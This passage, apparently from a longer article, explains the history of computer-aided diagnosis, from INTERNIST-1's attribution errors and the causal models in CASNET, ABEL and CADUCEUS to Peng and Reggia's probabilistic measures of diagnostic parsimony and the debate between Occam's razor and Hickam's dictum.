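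The program also did not represent time, and it combined everything the user entered into one list. Miller illustrates the problem with two patients. One has appendicitis, with pain that begins around the navel, moves to the lower right abdomen some hours later, and is followed by fever. The other has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, with long-standing fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, and only later pain around the navel. The entries for the two patients would be identical, except that one would include "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic".

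Knowing the order of events would also have helped catch wrong attributions, since an effect cannot come before its cause. If a patient's potassium was low before the confusion began, encephalopathy cannot have lowered it. Pople adds that the early symptoms of a disease should precede those of its active stage, and that a program cannot enforce this order if the disease's profile mixes all the stages together.

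The developers could build time into individual findings. Myers mentions a finding for a blood transfusion two to six months before the onset of hepatitis B. In 1987 he still considered the general problem of representing time unsolved, both in INTERNIST-1 and in QMR, the program he and Miller later developed from it. Thirty years later, *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* judged that methods of representing time were still not mature enough for diagnostic programs to use.

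Pople traced the attribution errors to the knowledge base, which had "compiled out" the mechanisms. A profile records that a finding goes with a disease, and how often, but not how the disease produces it. For example, cirrhosis can make a patient pale through bleeding from varices, or because an enlarged spleen destroys red blood cells. Pople identified nine routes from some form of cirrhosis to pallor, but a profile has a single entry for all of them. With only that entry, a program cannot check whether any of the routes was operating in this patient. It also cannot detect that two findings share a route, as bilirubin in the blood and in the urine do, or that the causation runs the other way, as with the low potassium.

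In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) described similar weaknesses in other programs that matched patients against profiles. These programs could not account for severity, change over time, the effects of earlier treatment, or one disease altering the appearance of another. For example, a patient with alcoholic hepatitis who has taken a drug to bring down a fever may have a normal temperature, and INTERNIST-1 would then subtract 15 points from the correct diagnosis. The reviewers attributed these weaknesses to the programs' lack of knowledge about how diseases work in the body. They had an interest in that answer because they had worked together on a program that reasoned about causes, but the INTERNIST-1 developers had reached the same view of their own system five years earlier.

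### Why the program could not recover from a wrong attribution

A physician who attributes a finding to the wrong disease may later notice that something doesn't fit and correct the mistake. Three of INTERNIST-1's rules made such corrections difficult or impossible.

One reason was that once INTERNIST-1 concluded a disease, it removed the findings on that disease's profile, and they no longer prompted new hypotheses. It did the same with findings entered later, so a new finding that could have pointed to a second disease was marked as explained if it was on the profile of a disease already concluded. In the bleeding ulcer example, the vomited blood would be removed, and what remained, perhaps a little indigestion, might be too unimportant to keep the program running.

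INTERNIST-1's conclusions were also final, so the findings it had credited to a disease stayed credited to that disease whatever later tests showed. When two diseases in the same patient could both cause a finding, the program credited it to whichever disease it concluded first and scored the other without those points. Pople himself wrote that a program that narrows its attention by rules of thumb must be able to undo the narrowing. INTERNIST-1 could do this freely before it reached a conclusion, by switching to another group of diseases, but not afterwards.

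Finally, the program worked on one problem at a time, which Miller and colleagues compared to tunnel vision. In the 1969 case of the woman with chronic active hepatitis, the program began by setting aside the fluid in her abdomen, a flapping tremor of the hands and a high level of ammonia in her blood, because none of these was on the hepatitis profile. These findings would suggest advanced liver disease to a physician, but the program's scoring counted them against hepatitis because it used the links between diseases only after reaching a conclusion. The program did diagnose the complications later, so this did no harm in this case.

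Pople also describes a patient with leptospirosis, an infection people can catch from animals. The patient had a high fever, signs of liver and kidney trouble, and recent contact with small wild animals. Pople thought most experienced physicians would put these facts together and consider leptospirosis from the start. INTERNIST-1 could not combine them this way, and began with narrower problems.

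### What the loose structure was good for

Pople believed that the same looseness did much to make the program robust. It formed its groups of competing diseases afresh from the patient's findings and was not committed to any of them, so he thought a wrong starting point rarely led to a false conclusion. He conceded that nothing in the program's logic guaranteed this, and that the program sometimes ended with a wrong diagnosis.

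His "rarely" is a developer's impression from hundreds of cases, not a count. It also refers only to false conclusions, whereas the harm from a wrong attribution is often that a second disease goes undiagnosed. A program that mostly avoids false conclusions can still miss the cause of a low potassium level.

Miller and colleagues point out that working on one problem at a time also let the program ignore stray findings, which had defeated their first program, and temporarily set aside those that belonged to another disease. Profiles without mechanisms were also useful when information was missing. If a patient vomits blood and nobody has yet examined the oesophagus, a program that required confirmed varices would have to wait, while INTERNIST-1 could consider portal hypertension at once and ask about varices later.

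Pople described the difficulty as something of a paradox. A program needs detailed knowledge of how diseases work to test its attributions, but if it has to work through all that detail, it may miss that a single disease would account for most of the patient's problems.

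## Did a causal model of disease solve the problem?

INTERNIST-1's designers had cut most bodily mechanisms out of their first program because its searches took too long. By 1982, INTERNIST-1's errors of attribution had convinced Pople that the mechanisms had to be restored. He was designing a successor, CADUCEUS, to hold them in a causal network, a graph that links diseases, intermediate states and findings by cause and effect. Meanwhile, researchers at Rutgers University and MIT had built causal networks for much smaller areas of medicine.

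### A common cause several links away

A causal network works well when a patient has one puzzling finding. Pople drew a small network in which eight diseases can cause jaundice, including a gallstone in the bile duct, viral hepatitis and haemolytic anaemia, in which red blood cells break down too fast. In this network, jaundice has only two immediate causes, a build-up of bilirubin that the liver has processed or a build-up of bilirubin that it has not. A simple blood test distinguishes them. If the processed form is high, the cause is either blocked bile flow or damaged liver cells, and routine enzyme tests may distinguish those too. The program can use cheap tests to shorten the list of diseases and put off a biopsy until only a few remain.

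Suppose a patient with jaundice is also pale. In Pople's network, the immediate causes of pallor are anaemia and shock (a failure of the circulation). Neither is an immediate cause of jaundice, so a program that works back one link at a time finds no connection between the two findings at the first step. Haemolytic anaemia, further back in the network, makes a patient pale and also releases bilirubin into the blood, which causes jaundice. Three forms of cirrhosis, and a blockage of the veins that drain the liver, can also cause both findings. These diseases are up to five links from the findings, and Pople thought the distance could be a dozen links or more in a fuller network.

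To find these meeting points, the program must trace the chains of causes back from both findings. If every state had three possible causes, each finding would have 243 chains of five links behind it, and 531,441 chains of twelve. More medical detail therefore makes the common cause harder to find, which is the source of the paradox Pople described.

A program also cannot always settle each link in a causal chain before moving to the next. Severe low blood pressure may be due to any of three types of shock, but doctors define the types by their causes, such as a heart attack, blood loss or bacteria in the blood. The program therefore cannot determine the type without considering the cause.

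Pople's group had also tried classifying diseases by organ and type, which leads quickly to a common cause. An enlarged liver shows that the liver or bile ducts are involved, and a hard, finely nodular edge suggests scarring, so cirrhosis becomes a candidate cause of both the jaundice and the pallor. But like INTERNIST-1's profiles, the classification leaves out the ways cirrhosis can cause pallor.

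### CASNET and the advantages of a small field

The Rutgers group kept its network manageable by limiting it to glaucoma, a group of eye diseases that can destroy the optic nerve, usually through raised pressure in the eye. *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation* (Kulikowski and Weiss, 1982) explains that researchers understood the causes of glaucoma fairly well, that it is almost entirely confined to one organ, and that doctors have only a few major tests and treatments for it. The group's program, CASNET (causal-associational network), contained more than 100 states and 400 tests.

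CASNET separated a patient's findings from the internal states that produce them. It weighted each link between two states by how strongly one causes the other. For example, raised pressure usually causes cupping, a hollowing of the head of the optic nerve. CASNET defined a disease mainly as a pathway through these states, whereas INTERNIST-1 used a list of findings. CASNET used the findings to mark each state as confirmed, denied or undetermined, then based its diagnosis on the pattern of confirmed and denied states. A denied state could therefore count against a disease even when the disease's later effects were present. INTERNIST-1 could not do this for a patient who vomited blood but had no varices.

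At a 1976 symposium, specialists discussed the case of an 87-year-old man with a painful right eye. The pressure was 33 in that eye and 11 in the other. CASNET diagnosed angle-closure glaucoma, in which the eye's drainage channel closes. Because the channel was closed in one eye and open in the other, it also suggested a rarer mechanism called ciliary block, which pushes the lens forward. One of the specialists drew the same inference. The mechanism mattered for treatment because the usual eye drops narrow the pupil, whereas ciliary block calls for drops that widen it. CASNET still recommended the usual drops, and its developers later added a warning to the recommendation.

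Ophthalmologists tried CASNET on their own difficult cases at a conference that year. Of the 44 who rated its clinical proficiency, 34 rated it expert or very competent and two rated it inadequate. These were volunteers at an exhibition stand, so the ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. The two inadequate ratings are more informative, because in both cases a significant part of the diagnosis was diseases other than glaucoma, which the network did not contain. When a Japanese researcher ran the program on 12 complex cases from a Tokyo specialist, its conclusions substantially matched the specialist's in 11. The exception was Harada's disease, a cause of glaucoma characteristic of Japan.

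A link in CASNET recorded the strength of the causal relation between raised pressure and cupping, but the program could not use it to calculate how much cupping a given pressure should produce over a given time. CASNET therefore could not check whether a cause was large enough to produce its supposed effect.

### ABEL's five levels

Ramesh Patil built ABEL at MIT to make such calculations for disorders of the salts and acidity of the blood. *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis* (Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz, 1981) points out that many such patients have several disorders at once, and that one disorder can change how another appears.

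A link in ABEL related the severity and duration of a cause to those of its effect. *Modeling Knowledge of the Patient in Acid-Base and Electrolyte Disorders* (Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz, 1982) illustrates this with diarrhoea and metabolic acidosis, a disorder in which the blood has too little bicarbonate to neutralise acid. An older program might record that diarrhoea causes acidosis with a probability of 0.7. A link in ABEL could specify that severe diarrhoea lasting more than two days causes moderately severe acidosis, or only mild acidosis if the patient has recently taken bicarbonate.

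ABEL described each illness at five levels of detail. At the top level, diarrhoea causes dehydration. At a middle level, diarrhoea causes a loss of fluid from the bowel, which causes dehydration. At the bottom level, the program broke the lost fluid down into water and dissolved salts, using the concentrations in this table. The unit is the milliequivalent per litre (mEq/L), which measures how much electric charge the dissolved particles carry in each litre.

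| Substance | Fluid lost from the lower bowel | Blood plasma |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 100–110 | 138–145 |
| Potassium | 30–40 | 4–5 |
| Chloride | 60–90 | 100–110 |
| Bicarbonate | 30–60 | 24–28 |

The fluid lost in diarrhoea contains much more potassium than plasma does, and usually more bicarbonate, so the concentrations of both in the blood fall. The fluid contains less sodium and chloride than plasma, so their concentrations rise unless the patient replaces the water.

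For each patient, ABEL built a "patient-specific model", a causal network containing only the states and links needed to explain that patient's findings, worked out at all five levels. It built a separate model for each rival explanation. The parts of a model had to be consistent with one another, so an explanation that looked sensible at the top level could fail because the quantities did not match at the bottom.

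### Adding up opposing effects

Patil and colleagues demonstrated the method on a 40-year-old patient who had had moderately severe diarrhoea for two days. They first gave ABEL only the blood results. Bicarbonate was 15, potassium was 3.0, carbon dioxide pressure was 30 (normally about 40) and pH was 7.32 (normally about 7.40, and a lower value means more acid).

ABEL listed four disorders or combinations of disorders that could produce these results. It dropped two, largely because combinations of three disorders are rare, and built a model for each of the other two. It ranked metabolic acidosis alone above a combination of two breathing disorders because it was the simpler explanation.

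In the model for metabolic acidosis, two effects act on the pH. Losing bicarbonate lowers it. The patient responds by breathing faster, which removes carbon dioxide and raises it again. The standard formula for blood acidity shows the size of each effect:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure))

| Situation | Bicarbonate | Carbon dioxide pressure | pH |
|---|---|---|---|
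| Normal | 24 | 40 | 7.40 |
| Bicarbonate lost, breathing unchanged | 15 | 40 | 7.20 |
| The patient | 15 | 30 | 7.32 |

The loss of bicarbonate lowers the pH by 0.20 and the faster breathing raises it by 0.12, for a net fall of 0.08. ABEL represented the two changes as separate components of the final pH.

ABEL treated potassium the same way. When the blood becomes more acid, potassium moves out of the cells into the blood. A rough textbook rule is that the blood level rises by 0.6 mEq/L for each 0.1 fall in pH, which would mean a rise of about 0.5 mEq/L in this patient. If the patient's normal level was 4.5, the acidity alone would have raised it to about 5.0. The measured level was 3.0, so something else had lowered it by about 2.0, more than the 1.5 difference from normal. ABEL printed its conclusion in English: "The acidemia partly compensates the suspected moderate hypokalemia". In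 other words, the potassium loss was worse than the blood test suggested, because the acidity had partly offset it.

ABEL marked this loss as unexplained, and the researchers then proposed diarrhoea as the cause. The program calculated how severe the diarrhoea would have to be and tested the idea at the lower levels of its model. The model already traced the low blood potassium back to a loss of potassium from the body, and lacked only the link from that loss to the loss of bowel fluid. Bowel fluid also contains bicarbonate, so diarrhoea could explain the acidosis too. ABEL could therefore use detailed mechanisms to connect two findings to one cause, though it did so in a field small enough for it to work through them.

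The same arithmetic can reveal a second disease. Suppose a patient has lost potassium through both diarrhoea and vomiting, but nobody has mentioned the vomiting. Patil (1981) notes in *Causal Representation of Patient Illness for Electrolyte and Acid-Base Diagnosis* that INTERNIST-1 would attribute the whole fall in potassium to the diarrhoea, so the fall would not count as evidence of vomiting. If the potassium had fallen by 2.0 and the known diarrhoea accounted for only 1.2, ABEL would have reason to look for another cause of the remaining 0.8.

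Opposing effects can also cancel out. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, give the example of two diseases that together could leave the level of a substance in the blood normal, because one raises it and the other lowers it. Diarrhoea and vomiting can do this to bicarbonate, since diarrhoea lowers it by removing alkaline fluid and vomiting raises it by removing acid. If low bicarbonate had a frequency of 4 in one disease's profile and high bicarbonate had a frequency of 4 in the other's, INTERNIST-1 would subtract 15 points from each disease's score because the level was normal. ABEL could represent the normal level as a fall of 8 plus a rise of 8.

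However, a fall of 3 plus a rise of 3 would give the same result, as would no disturbance at all. The program needs other evidence to choose between these explanations, such as a low potassium level, which diarrhoea and vomiting can both cause. Patil and colleagues conceded that effects do not always add together, because the total may depend on the mechanisms involved, and left that problem for further study.

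### When a finding does not fit

ABEL's designers planned for results that contradict the leading hypothesis. In one of their examples, a patient has metabolic acidosis, and the question is whether diarrhoea or sudden kidney failure caused it. Diarrhoea predicts very little sodium in the urine and low potassium in the blood. Kidney failure predicts the reverse. The patient has a lot of sodium in the urine, which points to kidney failure, but slightly low potassium, which points to diarrhoea.

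Before lowering the score of either hypothesis, the program looks for what its designers call an excuse. The sodium result would fit diarrhoea if the patient had taken a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water, or had Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. The potassium result would fit kidney failure if the patient had taken a diuretic or had been vomiting. The patient has been vomiting, so kidney failure now fits both results, while diarrhoea still does not fit the sodium.

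This works because the program found an excuse that helps only one hypothesis. A diuretic would have helped both, so these two results could not have distinguished between them. Looking for excuses protects a correct hypothesis from a misleading result, but it can also protect a wrong one.

In their criticism of ABEL, Szolovits and Pauker argue that if a prediction fails, the mismatch does not show whether a more detailed analysis would rescue the hypothesis or whether the hypothesis is wrong and the program should switch to a rival. Szolovits knew the program well, having supervised Patil's thesis.

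Szolovits and Pauker also object to how ABEL used its five levels, which were meant to limit the computation that causal reasoning required. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits had described a plan to use simple associations for straightforward cases and move to deeper levels only when these failed. If a patient had lost too little blood to explain a severe anaemia, for instance, the program would look for other bleeding or consider a laboratory error. Szolovits and Pauker report that in practice ABEL tended to "dive" to its deepest level whenever an unexpected finding appeared, because it could calculate how disorders interact only at that level. The diarrhoea case supports this, since ABEL worked through the chemistry while setting up its first models. They considered the extra computation tolerable in such a narrow field, but too much for a program that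 had to cover all of medicine, where few patients match the textbook exactly.

A more basic obstacle is that ABEL depended on knowing the composition of body fluids and the effect of losing each one. Szolovits and Pauker argue that much of medicine is too poorly understood for even moderately accurate models. Good models exist for some systems, such as the circulation of the blood, but they need more detailed and consistent measurements than doctors can get from a patient.

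Leaving mechanisms out also causes problems, because the program then needs a separate entry for every combination of diseases that alter each other's effects. The 500 diseases in INTERNIST-1's knowledge base make 124,750 possible pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three. Only some of these would interact, but treatment makes interactions common. Szolovits and Pauker point out that doctors treat almost every disease they identify, often to correct the abnormalities it causes. Doctors may also start treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Many patients therefore have a partly treated disease that looks different from the program's profile of it.

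By 1982, Patil and colleagues had finished only the part of ABEL that builds the patient-specific model. They had simplified the part that chooses questions, partly because the computer lacked memory, and had not finished designing the part that recommends treatment. Their 1982 chapter reports worked cases but no trial comparing ABEL with clinicians.

### What CADUCEUS was to add

Pople wanted CADUCEUS to model disease mechanisms in detail while covering all of internal medicine. When he described it in 1982, the group was still entering its knowledge base, and his chapter illustrates the design with small examples and gives no test results. He had hoped to derive the new structures by applying rules to INTERNIST-1's knowledge base, but this failed because restoring the missing mechanisms required a lot of experts' time. Later summaries describe CADUCEUS as finished by the mid-1980s and covering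 up to 1,000 diseases. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, which counted Pople's design among the new causal programs, concluded in 1987 that such work had produced new insights but not yet clinically useful programs.

The design relied on what Pople called constrictors, findings that establish an intermediate state or a broad category of disease without identifying the disease itself. For example, swollen veins around the navel are strong evidence of portal hypertension, whatever its cause. Once the program has established portal hypertension, it can connect findings that looked unrelated. If the patient also has jaundice and vomits blood, scarring of the liver could explain all three findings, because it can cause both jaundice and portal hypertension, and portal hypertension can cause bleeding varices.

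CADUCEUS would also let a disease belong to several categories, which INTERNIST-1's hierarchy had not allowed. Viral hepatitis, for example, would be both an inflammation of liver cells and a viral infection, so a finding that pointed to the liver and one that pointed to a virus could lead to the same disease.

Pople answered his paradox with the planning link, a shortcut from a finding to a broad category containing at least one disease that can cause it. Jaundice, for example, would have one planning link to diseases of the liver and bile ducts and another to haemolytic anaemia. Pallor would have one to scarring diseases of the liver and another to anaemia in general. The program could compare these four links and find two possible common causes, scarring of the liver and haemolytic anaemia, without tracing the long causal chains.

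Planning links alone could mislead, however. Each link means only that some disease in the category can cause the finding, so two findings might be linked to the same category through different diseases. The program would therefore expand each link into the detailed causal chains it summarised and check whether the chains shared a cause. The chains would also include intermediate states that still needed confirming, such as varices between portal hypertension and vomited blood.

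A simpler solution would be to link every finding directly to everything that could eventually cause it. Pople rejected this because the list would mix diseases with the mechanisms through which they work. The list for jaundice would include both a gallstone and blocked bile flow, and a program might try to choose between them even though the gallstone causes jaundice by blocking that flow.

CADUCEUS was also meant to be able to withdraw a conclusion, which INTERNIST-1 could not do. It would keep several complete explanations of a case and record the assumptions behind each. If an examination of the oesophagus showed no varices, the program would discard every explanation in which varices caused the bleeding and return to those in which the bleeding was a separate problem. Pople also wanted physicians to be able to enter their own explanation and have the program criticise it.

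Keeping several explanations brought back the problem of too much computation in another form. Planning links let the program quickly discover that two findings might share a cause, but it still had to decide which findings to group together. Pople estimated that ten established findings or states could be combined in about ten million ways, and twenty in more than a trillion. No program could examine them all, so CADUCEUS would have to explore the most promising explanations first. Pople suggested using Occam's razor to rank them, favoring explanations with fewer unconnected parts. He warned that simplicity could guide the search but was not a valid basis for the final diagnosis.

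## What makes one set of diseases a better explanation than another?

If a patient may have several diseases at once, a program has to choose among sets of diseases. Five hundred diseases make 124,750 pairs, 20,708,500 groups of three and about 2.6 billion groups of four. Without a limit on the size of a set, the number of sets doubles with every disease in the knowledge base, so even a specialist program covering 50 diseases has about a million billion to choose from. Pople suggested using Occam's razor to decide which explanations to explore first, but a program needs an exact definition of simplicity to do that.

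Most early programs did not compare sets of diseases. MYCIN, the program for blood infections, recommended treatment for every infection it strongly suspected. Szolovits and Pauker explain that leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far riskier than treating one the patient does not have, so MYCIN did not need to determine whether the patient had one infection or two. The Present Illness Program treated all diseases as competing explanations unless its knowledge base linked them, and it did not indicate that some of the diseases on its list belonged together. INTERNIST-1 built sets one disease at a time but never compared one finished set with another.

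### Four definitions of simplicity

Yun Peng and James Reggia, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, worked on a general method called parsimonious covering theory. *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Peng and Reggia, 1986) defines a diagnostic problem as a set of disorders (diseases), a set of manifestations (findings), a causal relation between the two, and the manifestations that the patient has. The causal relation records only which diseases can cause which findings, and a disease need not always cause the findings linked to it. A cover is a set of diseases that together can cause every finding the patient has.

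Their example has four diseases and four findings. A dash in the table means that the disease cannot cause the finding, and the numbers are needed later.

| Disease | Prior probability | Finding A | Finding B | Finding C | Finding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | – | – | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | – | – | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.8 |

The patient has findings A and C, but not B or D. Disease 1 can cause both A and C, so any set that includes it is a cover, and there are eight of these. Diseases 2 and 3 together are also a cover, with or without disease 4. That makes ten covers out of 16 possible sets. Peng and Reggia compared four tests that researchers had used to pick out the simple ones:

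| Test | A cover passes if | Covers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single disorder | it contains only one disease | {1} |
| Minimality | no other cover contains fewer diseases | {1} |
| Irredundancy | removing any disease would leave a finding uncovered | {1}, {2, 3} |
| Relevance | every disease in it can cause at least one of the patient's findings | {1}, {2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} |

Each test is at least as permissive as the one above it. The single-disorder test fails whenever a patient has two unrelated diseases and no single disease can cause all the findings. Minimality allows several diseases, but only when no smaller number can explain the findings. Peng and Reggia came to doubt minimality from experience, because a physician faced with one very rare disease or two very common ones would at least consider the common pair. Relevance seemed too loose, since it accepted five covers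 even in this small example.

They had therefore settled on irredundancy by intuition. Raymond Reiter and Johan de Kleer, who studied the diagnosis of faulty devices, reached the same idea independently under other names. INTERNIST-1 had a similar rule, which treated two diseases as competitors when together they explained no more than one of them did alone.

### A formula for comparing sets

Peng and Reggia then tested these intuitions against probability. Their formula uses the prior probability of each disease and its causal strength, the probability that the disease, when present, causes a given finding. Causal strength differs from P(F | D), the probability of the finding in patients with the disease, because P(F | D) includes findings with other causes. A broken leg does not cause coughing, so its causal strength for a cough is 0, but P(cough | broken leg) is above 0 because some patients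 with broken legs also have colds.

Causal strengths make it easy to calculate the probability of a finding when a patient has several diseases. Suppose a patient has two diseases that can cause a fever, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. The patient has no fever only if neither disease causes one, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the probability of a fever is 0.8. This calculation assumes that diseases occur independently of one another, that a disease's causal strength stays the same whatever else the patient has, and that no finding occurs without a disease to cause it.

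Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of a set of diseases is proportional to a quantity that Peng and Reggia call its relative likelihood, L = L₁ × L₂ × L₃. Here c is the causal strength of a disease for a finding and p is a disease's prior probability:

- L₁ measures how well the set accounts for the findings that are present. For each one, take 1 − ∏(1 − c) over the diseases in the set, then multiply the results.
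- L₂ measures how well the set fits the findings that are absent. Multiply together (1 − c) for every disease in the set and every absent finding it can cause.
- L₃ measures how common the diseases are. Multiply together p/(1 − p) for every disease in the set.

For disease 1 alone, L₁ is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, the product of its strengths for findings A and C. L₂ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because the disease usually causes finding B and the patient does not have it. L₃ is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. The product of all three is about 0.00004.

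Diseases 2 and 3 each cause one of the two findings with a strength of 0.9, so L₁ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each can also cause finding D, which is absent, so L₂ is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. L₃ is (0.1/0.9) × (0.2/0.8), or about 0.028. Multiplying the three gives about 0.013, which is about 300 times the result for disease 1 alone.

| Set | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ | Relative likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
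| {1} | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.00004 | 0.3% |
| {2, 3} | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 96.4% |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.00028 | 0.000026 | 0.2% |
| {1, 3} | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.000074 | 0.6% |
| {2, 3, 4} | 0.81 | 0.056 | 0.0069 | 0.00032 | 2.4% |

The first three likelihoods are Peng and Reggia's. The other two, and the posterior probabilities, follow from their formula. They print 0.000064 for {1, 3}, apparently an arithmetic error. Each posterior probability is the set's relative likelihood divided by the total for all ten covers.

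Adding disease 1 to diseases 2 and 3 explains the findings that are present slightly better, raising L₁ from 0.81 to 0.84. But the patient would then probably also have finding B, and only 1 person in 100 has disease 1. All three diseases together are almost 500 times less likely than diseases 2 and 3 alone.

The three factors resemble INTERNIST-1's points for findings that were present, its penalties for findings that were absent, and the prior probabilities included in its evoking strengths. But the two methods treat unexplained findings very differently. INTERNIST-1 subtracted at most 40 points for a finding that a disease could not explain, whereas Peng and Reggia's formula gives a likelihood of zero to any set of diseases that cannot cause all of the patient's findings. The most probable set must therefore be a cover, but this depends entirely on the assumption that every finding has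 a cause in the knowledge base. The program would have to attribute a patient's fatigue to a disease even if it came from caring for a new baby.

The formula also treats every finding that the patient is not known to have as absent. Szolovits and Pauker object that such a model does not distinguish a finding that a test has ruled out from one that nobody has looked for. If nobody had tested for finding B, disease 1 should not lose four-fifths of its likelihood because B has not been found.

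### When the smallest cover is the most probable

Peng and Reggia used the formula to work out when each test of simplicity keeps the most probable set. Minimality keeps it when all the diseases are rare and about equally common, and their causal strengths are fairly large. Each extra disease then multiplies the likelihood by roughly the same small number. If every disease affected 1 person in 1,000, a set with one more disease would have to fit the findings about 1,000 times better to be more probable.

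The worked example shows why both conditions are needed. If all four diseases had a prior probability of 0.01, disease 1 alone would score 0.00004, and diseases 2 and 3 together would score 0.000046. The pair would still be slightly ahead, even though two rare diseases at once are much less common than one, because disease 1 seldom causes findings A and C. If its causal strength for each were 0.9, it would score 0.0016, about 35 times as much as the pair.

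Real diseases do not meet these conditions. Peng and Reggia say that prior probabilities and causal strengths in medicine vary by as much as a factor of a million. Before any findings are considered, a disease that affects 1 person in a million is 200 times less likely than the combination of two independent diseases that affect 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. Peng and Reggia conclude that minimality is generally not a reasonable test in medicine.

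Irredundancy does better but can also fail, which Peng and Reggia had not expected. Consider a patient with a disease that causes a cough in 2% of cases, and suppose that at this time of year 10% of people have a cold and half of all colds cause a cough. The patient has a cough. The known disease covers it, so adding a cold is redundant. But the probability of a cough from the disease alone is 0.02, and with a cold as well it is 0.51. After multiplying by the odds of having a cold, 0.1/0.9, the disease and the cold together score 0.057, almost three times as much as the disease alone. (A full calculation would also take account of other signs of a cold.)

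INTERNIST-1 ran the same risk when a diagnosis of portal hypertension covered the blood from an ulcer.

The relevance test is the least likely to discard the most probable set of diseases. Adding a disease that can cause none of the patient's findings makes a set more probable only if that disease's prior probability is above 50%, and Peng and Reggia put even colds and flu below 10%. But the test may still discard other sets worth knowing about. In the example, {2, 3, 4} fails because disease 4 causes neither A nor C, yet it is the second most probable set, because disease 4 is common and the patient could have it without showing any sign.

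Peng and Reggia proposed a two-stage search. A program would first find a few of the most likely irredundant covers, then check whether adding a relevant disease to any of them made it more likely. They had proved that this search always finds the most probable set of diseases, and said that it typically needed little extra checking.

### Occam's razor and Hickam's dictum

Physicians also disagree about whether one disease explains a patient's symptoms better than several. Teachers of medicine invoke Occam's razor when they tell students to look for one disease that explains everything. The reply, usually credited to the American physician John Hickam, is that "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases".

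The case report *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient with chest pain who was vomiting blood and struggling to breathe. Together, these symptoms suggest Boerhaave syndrome, a tear in the oesophagus. The patient turned out to have a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

Under Peng and Reggia's formula, both sayings are partly right. Every additional disease lowers the probability of an explanation, as the razor implies, but a common disease may lower it only slightly. A disease that the patient is already known to have does not count against any explanation, since it belongs in all of them. Neither saying accounts for how strongly each disease causes the findings, which determined the result in the worked example.

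How often one explanation is enough depends on which patients one studies. Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024), in *Hickam's Dictum*, made what they describe as the first formal analysis of multiple diagnoses. According to MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge*, they reviewed 220 case records and problem-solving exercises that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2023, and found that the final diagnosis unified every case. If 1.3% of such published cases had no unifying diagnosis, a sample of 220 would still include none of them about one time in 18, so the result is fairly strong for published puzzles. But journals choose these cases to teach, and may be less likely to choose a patient with two unrelated diseases.

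A "unifying" explanation can also be a chain in which one disease leads to another, so cirrhosis, portal hypertension and bleeding varices would count as one explanation. When the researchers collected published cases that invoked Hickam's dictum or challenged the razor, 40% of the multiple diagnoses were causally linked, and almost a third involved a disease the patient already had. Others were conditions without symptoms that doctors had discovered by accident. A research alert about the paper called cases of several independent diseases that each caused symptoms "a rare minority". Of 265 physicians whom Aberegg and colleagues surveyed, 79% also judged this the least likely kind of multiple diagnosis.

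Peng and Reggia's formula ignores these links because it assumes that diseases are independent. Suppose 1 person in 200 has cirrhosis, 1 in 300 has portal hypertension, and half of all patients with cirrhosis develop portal hypertension. Then 1 person in 400 has both. The formula would multiply the two priors and get 1 in 60,000, which makes the combination look 150 times rarer than it is. Peng and Reggia acknowledged that independence is unrealistic in some diagnostic problems and left the correction for later work.

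Evidence from ordinary practice gives more support to Hickam. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a study of 515 patients admitted to the internal medicine wards of a Swiss hospital, found that 70% had two or more chronic illnesses. In family medicine, *Comorbidity in primary care* concluded that most associations between common conditions are not causal. These findings do not contradict those of Aberegg and colleagues, because the studies counted different things. A patient may accumulate several unrelated conditions over the years and still have a single cause for a new fever.

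A known disease can still lead doctors to miss a new one. MDedge reports that older patients with a chronic illness were 30% to 60% less likely to receive treatment for an unrelated condition than similar patients without the illness. Some of that gap may exist because doctors chose to treat the more serious disease first. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, physicians watched videos of patients with more than one disease, and the less related the diseases were, the harder they were to detect.

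Redelmeier and Shafir (2023), in *The Fallacy of a Single Diagnosis*, tested how knowing one diagnosis affects judgments about another. They described an intensive care nurse with a fever, fatigue and a sore throat to 200 health care workers, and said that 10% of COVID tests in her area were positive. Half the participants read that she had tested positive for mononucleosis, and half that she had tested negative. Of those who read that she had mononucleosis, 17% thought her chance of having COVID was below the norm for the area, compared with 5% of the others. Surveys of 1,104 members of the public, using flu and strep throat as the other diagnosis, gave similar results.

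Redelmeier and Shafir call this a misconception about probability because, as they correctly note, having flu does not protect anyone against COVID. But a confirmed diagnosis can still make a second one less likely, because it accounts for the symptoms that raised the suspicion. Suppose flu and COVID each infect 3% of people independently, each causes a certain set of symptoms half the time, and nothing else causes them. A person with the symptoms has a 51% chance of having COVID. If a test then confirms flu, the chance falls to 4.4%, still above the population rate of 3%. The participants were comparing the patient with people who had taken a COVID test, many of whom presumably had symptoms, so some of those who answered "below the norm" may have been reasoning correctly.

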